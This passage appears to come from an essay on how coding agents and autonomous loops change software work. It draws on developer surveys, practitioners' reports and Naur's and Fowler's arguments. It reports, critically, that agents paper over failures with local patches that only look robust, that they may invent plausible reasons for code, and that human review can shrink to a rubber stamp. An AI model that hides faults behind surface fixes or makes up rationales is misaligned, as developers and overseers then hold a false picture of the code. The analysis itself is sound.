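In the same study, people described how they had lost time. Of 67 substantive answers, 49% mentioned wrong or low-quality output, 21% prompting and steering, and 18% checking. These categories overlap, since developers usually discover wrong output by checking it. The study's question about hours saved left out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated work. If an agent saves one developer three hours and a colleague then spends two hours reviewing the patch, the first developer will report three hours saved, but the team has gained only one hour.

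Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*, based on more than 1,100 responses, attributes the lack of larger productivity gains to a "verification bottleneck". Sonar sells tools that check code, so it has an interest in that conclusion. According to InfoQ, Atlassian found that engineering leaders spend more time managing and correcting AI output than developers do. Surveys of developers alone could therefore miss much of the time spent checking AI output.

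### What developers want to keep

Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, asked about specific tasks, which is more informative than a general question about trust. In August and September 2026, 171 agent users said who should do each of 19 tasks. These are some of the results, with "human" and "agent" each including people who answered "mainly":

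| Task | Human | Both about equally | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Decide what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Decide when and why to refactor | 74% | 17% | 9% |
| Define what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Judge which information matters for a task | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Review a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |
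| Split work into pieces a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Implement a change and check it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Make throwaway prototypes | 4% | 12% | 84% |

Most respondents want people to set the goal and make the final decision, and agents to write the code. They are evenly divided on who should review it. A developer can therefore decide to ship based on an agent's report, without having read much of the change.

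Ververs and colleagues compared these answers with how four early adopters, including Ronacher and Willison, had described their work in 2025. The early adopters had judged which information matters and split up the work themselves, whereas respondents now share both tasks with agents.

The researchers asked who *should* do each task, so the answers may not match what developers do when they are busy. They recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of the respondents who named a country worked in Germany. Respondents in Germany and elsewhere gave similar answers, but the sample could still consist of unusually keen users.

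Interviews suggest that developers sometimes delegate more narrowly in practice. Those interviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents only small, well-defined tasks when working on live enterprise software, and these tasks often took the agent a minute or less. One developer let an agent run for 20 to 25 minutes, but on a prototype.

### Writing loops instead of code

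Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a much bigger change. In an interview published on 2 June 2026, quoted by Lulla and colleagues, he said that loops now do the prompting, and that "My job is to write loops." Five days later Peter Steinberger, who created the agent OpenClaw, told developers to do the same.

The best argument that coding agents change the nature of software development is that developers hand over decisions as well as typing. Osmani sorted loops by what the developer gives up. In the simplest kind, the developer still reviews every turn. The developer can then hand over the decision to stop, next the decision to start, and finally the writing of the prompt.

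Suppose a team has tests that sometimes fail for no clear reason. A developer could ask an agent to fix each one, or write a loop that looks for such tests every night, starts an agent on each, reruns the repaired test 50 times, and refers the test to a person after three failed repairs. With the loop, the developer writes only the rules for finding work and accepting results, while the loop sends the requests and the agents write the fixes. That would meet the first section's criterion of a change in what people write.

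In *everything is a ralph loop*, Huntley wants loops that develop products and optimise them for revenue, which would mean the loops also decide what to build. Huntley has published the code for this system but tells others not to use it.

Advocates cite large results. An engineer at the payments company Stripe said its internal agents produce about 1,300 pull requests a week, and Osmani reported that Mozilla used a loop to produce 423 security fixes for Firefox in a month. Lulla and colleagues know of no published study or dataset that supports these figures. Cherny's account of his own working day is credible, but he works for a company that earns more when customers run more loops, and few developers know the tool as well as he does.

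A more moderate account is that the change is large but people remain in charge. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) calls the change a "discontinuity" and describes the new arrangement as "delegated execution under human supervision". This description fits the survey by Ververs and colleagues better than Cherny's does.

### The same cycle with a larger unit of work

Other developers think little has changed except the size of each step. Fortran programmers in 1957 already wrote, ran and corrected code in a repeated cycle. A developer who used to go through this cycle for every function can now do so for every feature, while an agent runs the smaller cycles inside it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng similarly distinguishes an agent's loop, which takes minutes, from the loops of developer and user feedback around it, which take hours to weeks.

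Critics of loop engineering call it "a renamed cron job". A cron job is a command that a computer runs on a schedule. Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, examined this claim using about 210 replies from practitioners. He found that most of the concrete examples were scheduled jobs or programs triggered by events, with a more capable agent doing the task.

Public code supports that description. Lulla and colleagues confirmed autonomous loops in 217 repositories. In 180 of them, the loops ran mainly in response to events in the repository, mostly to review pull requests, and in another 21 they ran on a schedule. Few of the loops in these repositories resemble Cherny's.

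The cycle is old, but it used to include a person who could understand what had changed. If the unit of work grows enough, that check can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. The Fortran programmer could reread all 47 statements, but nobody at GitHub read all 800,000 lines of the new Copilot runtime. Commenters in Orosz's discussion warn that loops running every night can open more pull requests than a team can review, so approval becomes a "rubber stamp".

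### Effort moves to specifying and verifying

Lhotka (2026), an experienced open-source developer, says in *Closing the Loop* that the big gain from agents comes from their ability to verify their own work rather than from how fast they write code. If an agent can build the program, run the tests and read the logs without waiting for a person, each attempt takes minutes instead of hours. Lhotka thinks that whether this works is mostly decided before the agent writes any code.

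If the task is "Make the login page better", neither the agent nor the developer can tell when it is done. Lhotka would first agree on a definition of done, such as a failing test or a list of acceptance criteria, and include targets for speed, memory and cost if they matter. The developer would also make sure the agent can operate the program through commands, because an agent that needs a person to click through the screens can't check its own work. The agent can then use logs and traces (records of a request's path through several services) to see what went wrong.

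This explains why the same agent can be very useful on one project and disappointing on another. It also fits what respondents told Ververs and colleagues they want to keep. But even Lhotka often has the agent draft the specification and then corrects it, so much of the effort of specifying becomes another kind of review.

Lhotka also says that the usual bottleneck is missing tools, not the model's reasoning. The studies of failed runs give some reason to doubt this, since most of the agents that failed on Terminal-Bench already had the information they needed but misused it. Those models were older, but better tools can't help an agent that doesn't act on their output.

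The surveys above show where developers think responsibility belongs and what annoys them. This is weaker evidence than data on their hours would be, and it doesn't show whether those hours have moved in the same way.

### Two uneasy witnesses

In the post where he named and defined loop engineering, Osmani wrote that it may be the future but that he was sceptical, and he warned readers to watch the cost. One loop for fixing failed builds reportedly used about eight million tokens in 48 hours. Osmani has since advised teams to choose a level of autonomy for each task, and to raise it only as far as they can verify the result at an acceptable cost.

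He also warns of "comprehension debt", the growing gap between what is in the repository and what its developers understand. The gap may be hardest to notice when a loop works well, because then no one has to read the code.

Ronacher has tried loops and had little success with them on code he cares about. He mainly complains that models respond to each failure with a local defence. Suppose some stored orders have no currency. A careful programmer might change the program so that it can't save such an order. An agent is more likely to make the receipt page assume dollars, then add the same assumption to the refund page when that fails too. Each fix makes the program look more robust, but the program still saves orders without a currency, and a loop adds more of these fixes with nobody watching.

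Ronacher thinks hands-off agents were producing worse code in June 2026 than agents had the previous autumn, because they now worked for half an hour or more without a person correcting them. This is one programmer's judgement, and he says it is partly a matter of taste. But SlopCodeBench also found that agents' programs usually became more complex and repetitive with each change.

Ronacher also finds that loops work well for some tasks. He used one to port one of his libraries to Go, and recommends them for performance experiments, security scanning and research. In most of these cases the agent either transforms existing code or writes code that nobody plans to keep. He thinks this matters more than having an objective check, since a loop can make progress even when another language model judges the results. This explanation for the success of ports differs from the one in the previous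 section. The Bun port fits both, since it had existing code and an excellent test suite.

Despite his own results, Ronacher has no doubt that loops will spread. Attackers will run them against other people's software, and maintainers will need their own loops to sort the security reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, already struggle with the number of reports they receive, most of them AI-generated. Companies whose rivals build faster will also feel pressure to use loops.

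This could leave teams with code they can't maintain without the models that wrote it. Ronacher asks what would happen if trade restrictions cut off access to the best models. US export controls did make Claude Fable unavailable for a time that year.

### Naur: a program as a theory in people's heads

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave the classic reason to worry about code nobody understands. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that programmers mainly produce a theory of how the program deals with the world, which the code and documents express only partly. Someone who has the theory can explain why each part of the program is the way it is and see how a new request fits in.

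Naur's main example was a compiler that one group wrote and a second set out to extend. The second group had the full source code, good documentation and advice from the first, but still proposed several additions that ignored what the design already offered and would have spoiled it. The original programmers spotted this at once and suggested simpler changes. Years later, after other people had taken over, the original structure was still visible, but later additions had made it useless.

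Naur said that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs, and that nobody can fully recover the theory from documents alone. By that standard, a program whose code nobody has read may never have been alive. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) similarly compares code to the visible part of an iceberg, and the knowledge needed to maintain the system to the part below the surface.

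Teams can lose this knowledge even if each developer understands their own part. *The Tower Keeps Rising* (Ronacher, 2026) recalls that before agents, a developer who wanted to change someone else's storage layer had to read the code and ask its author questions. Much of that delay was waste, but some of it spread understanding. "This friction synchronizes people," Ronacher writes in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. An agent can make the same change without the two developers speaking.

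One reply is that the agent can work out the theory again whenever someone needs it. In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, 70% of respondents wanted agents to do most of the work of tracing how code runs and summarising it. An agent can often explain what a function does by tracing the code, but it can't recover a reason nobody recorded, such as a promise to one customer, and it may supply a plausible one instead. The experiment by Pan and colleagues is somewhat reassuring, because agents built on their own correct code as well as they built on the developers' code. But it covered only three changes, while the damage to Naur's compiler took years.

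Another reply is that people never fully understood large systems anyway. Ronacher accepts this and compares engineers who diagnose big distributed systems to doctors who observe symptoms and try remedies. Companies also depend on old programs whose developers left long ago. These programs show that software can survive without its theory, though they are notoriously slow and risky to change.

Agents may also make Naur's remedy for a dead program more practical. He advised throwing away its text and letting a new team solve the problem afresh, which was usually too expensive. If agents can rewrite a program in weeks, losing the theory of the old code matters less, provided someone still knows what the program is for. Even though Sumner knew the original Bun, some faults got into the port.

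Perhaps developers need a theory of the design but not of every line. Steinberger works roughly this way, keeping control of the architecture and checking the code selectively. How much detail the theory needs probably depends on the program. A wrong assumption about currency could stay hidden for years in an accounting system, but would hardly matter in a throwaway prototype.

### Fowler: abstraction without repeatability

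Supporters of agents often compare them to compilers, arguing that programmers can stop reading source code just as they stopped reading machine code. Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, answered this in *LLMs bring new nature of abstraction* (2025). He expected language models to change programming about as much as the first high-level languages did, but he noted that those languages raised the level of abstraction and still gave repeatable results. With a language model, a developer who saves a prompt alongside the code may get a different program from it the next day.

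Fowler's argument is stronger if it concerns the lack of defined meaning in prompts as well as the randomness of models. The simplest reply is to make the model repeatable by fixing its settings and removing the randomness from its choice of words, but a prompt would still lack the defined meaning of a Fortran statement. Even a perfectly repeatable model could choose a different database after someone reworded one sentence of the prompt.

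Most teams also keep the agent's code instead of regenerating it, so the randomness affects only how they got it. If they regenerate it, many different versions can be acceptable as long as they pass good tests. But the versions may differ in behavior the tests don't cover, as the Zig and Rust versions of Bun did.

Software teams already manage some components that behave unpredictably. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) observes that products now combine ordinary code with trained models, prompts and tests of their behaviour, and argues that this extends software engineering without replacing it. A commenter in Orosz's discussion similarly thought that the new part of a loop is the unpredictable worker, which needs guardrails that an ordinary scheduled job doesn't.

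Two programmers given the same request will also write different programs, and managers expect this. Fowler's argument is therefore a strong objection to treating an agent as a compiler, but a much weaker objection to delegating work to it. An agent does differ from a human colleague on Naur's point. A manager can ask a programmer a month later why they chose one design over another. An agent's next run starts with no memory of the choice, so the reason is lost unless someone saved the trajectory or had the agent write it down.
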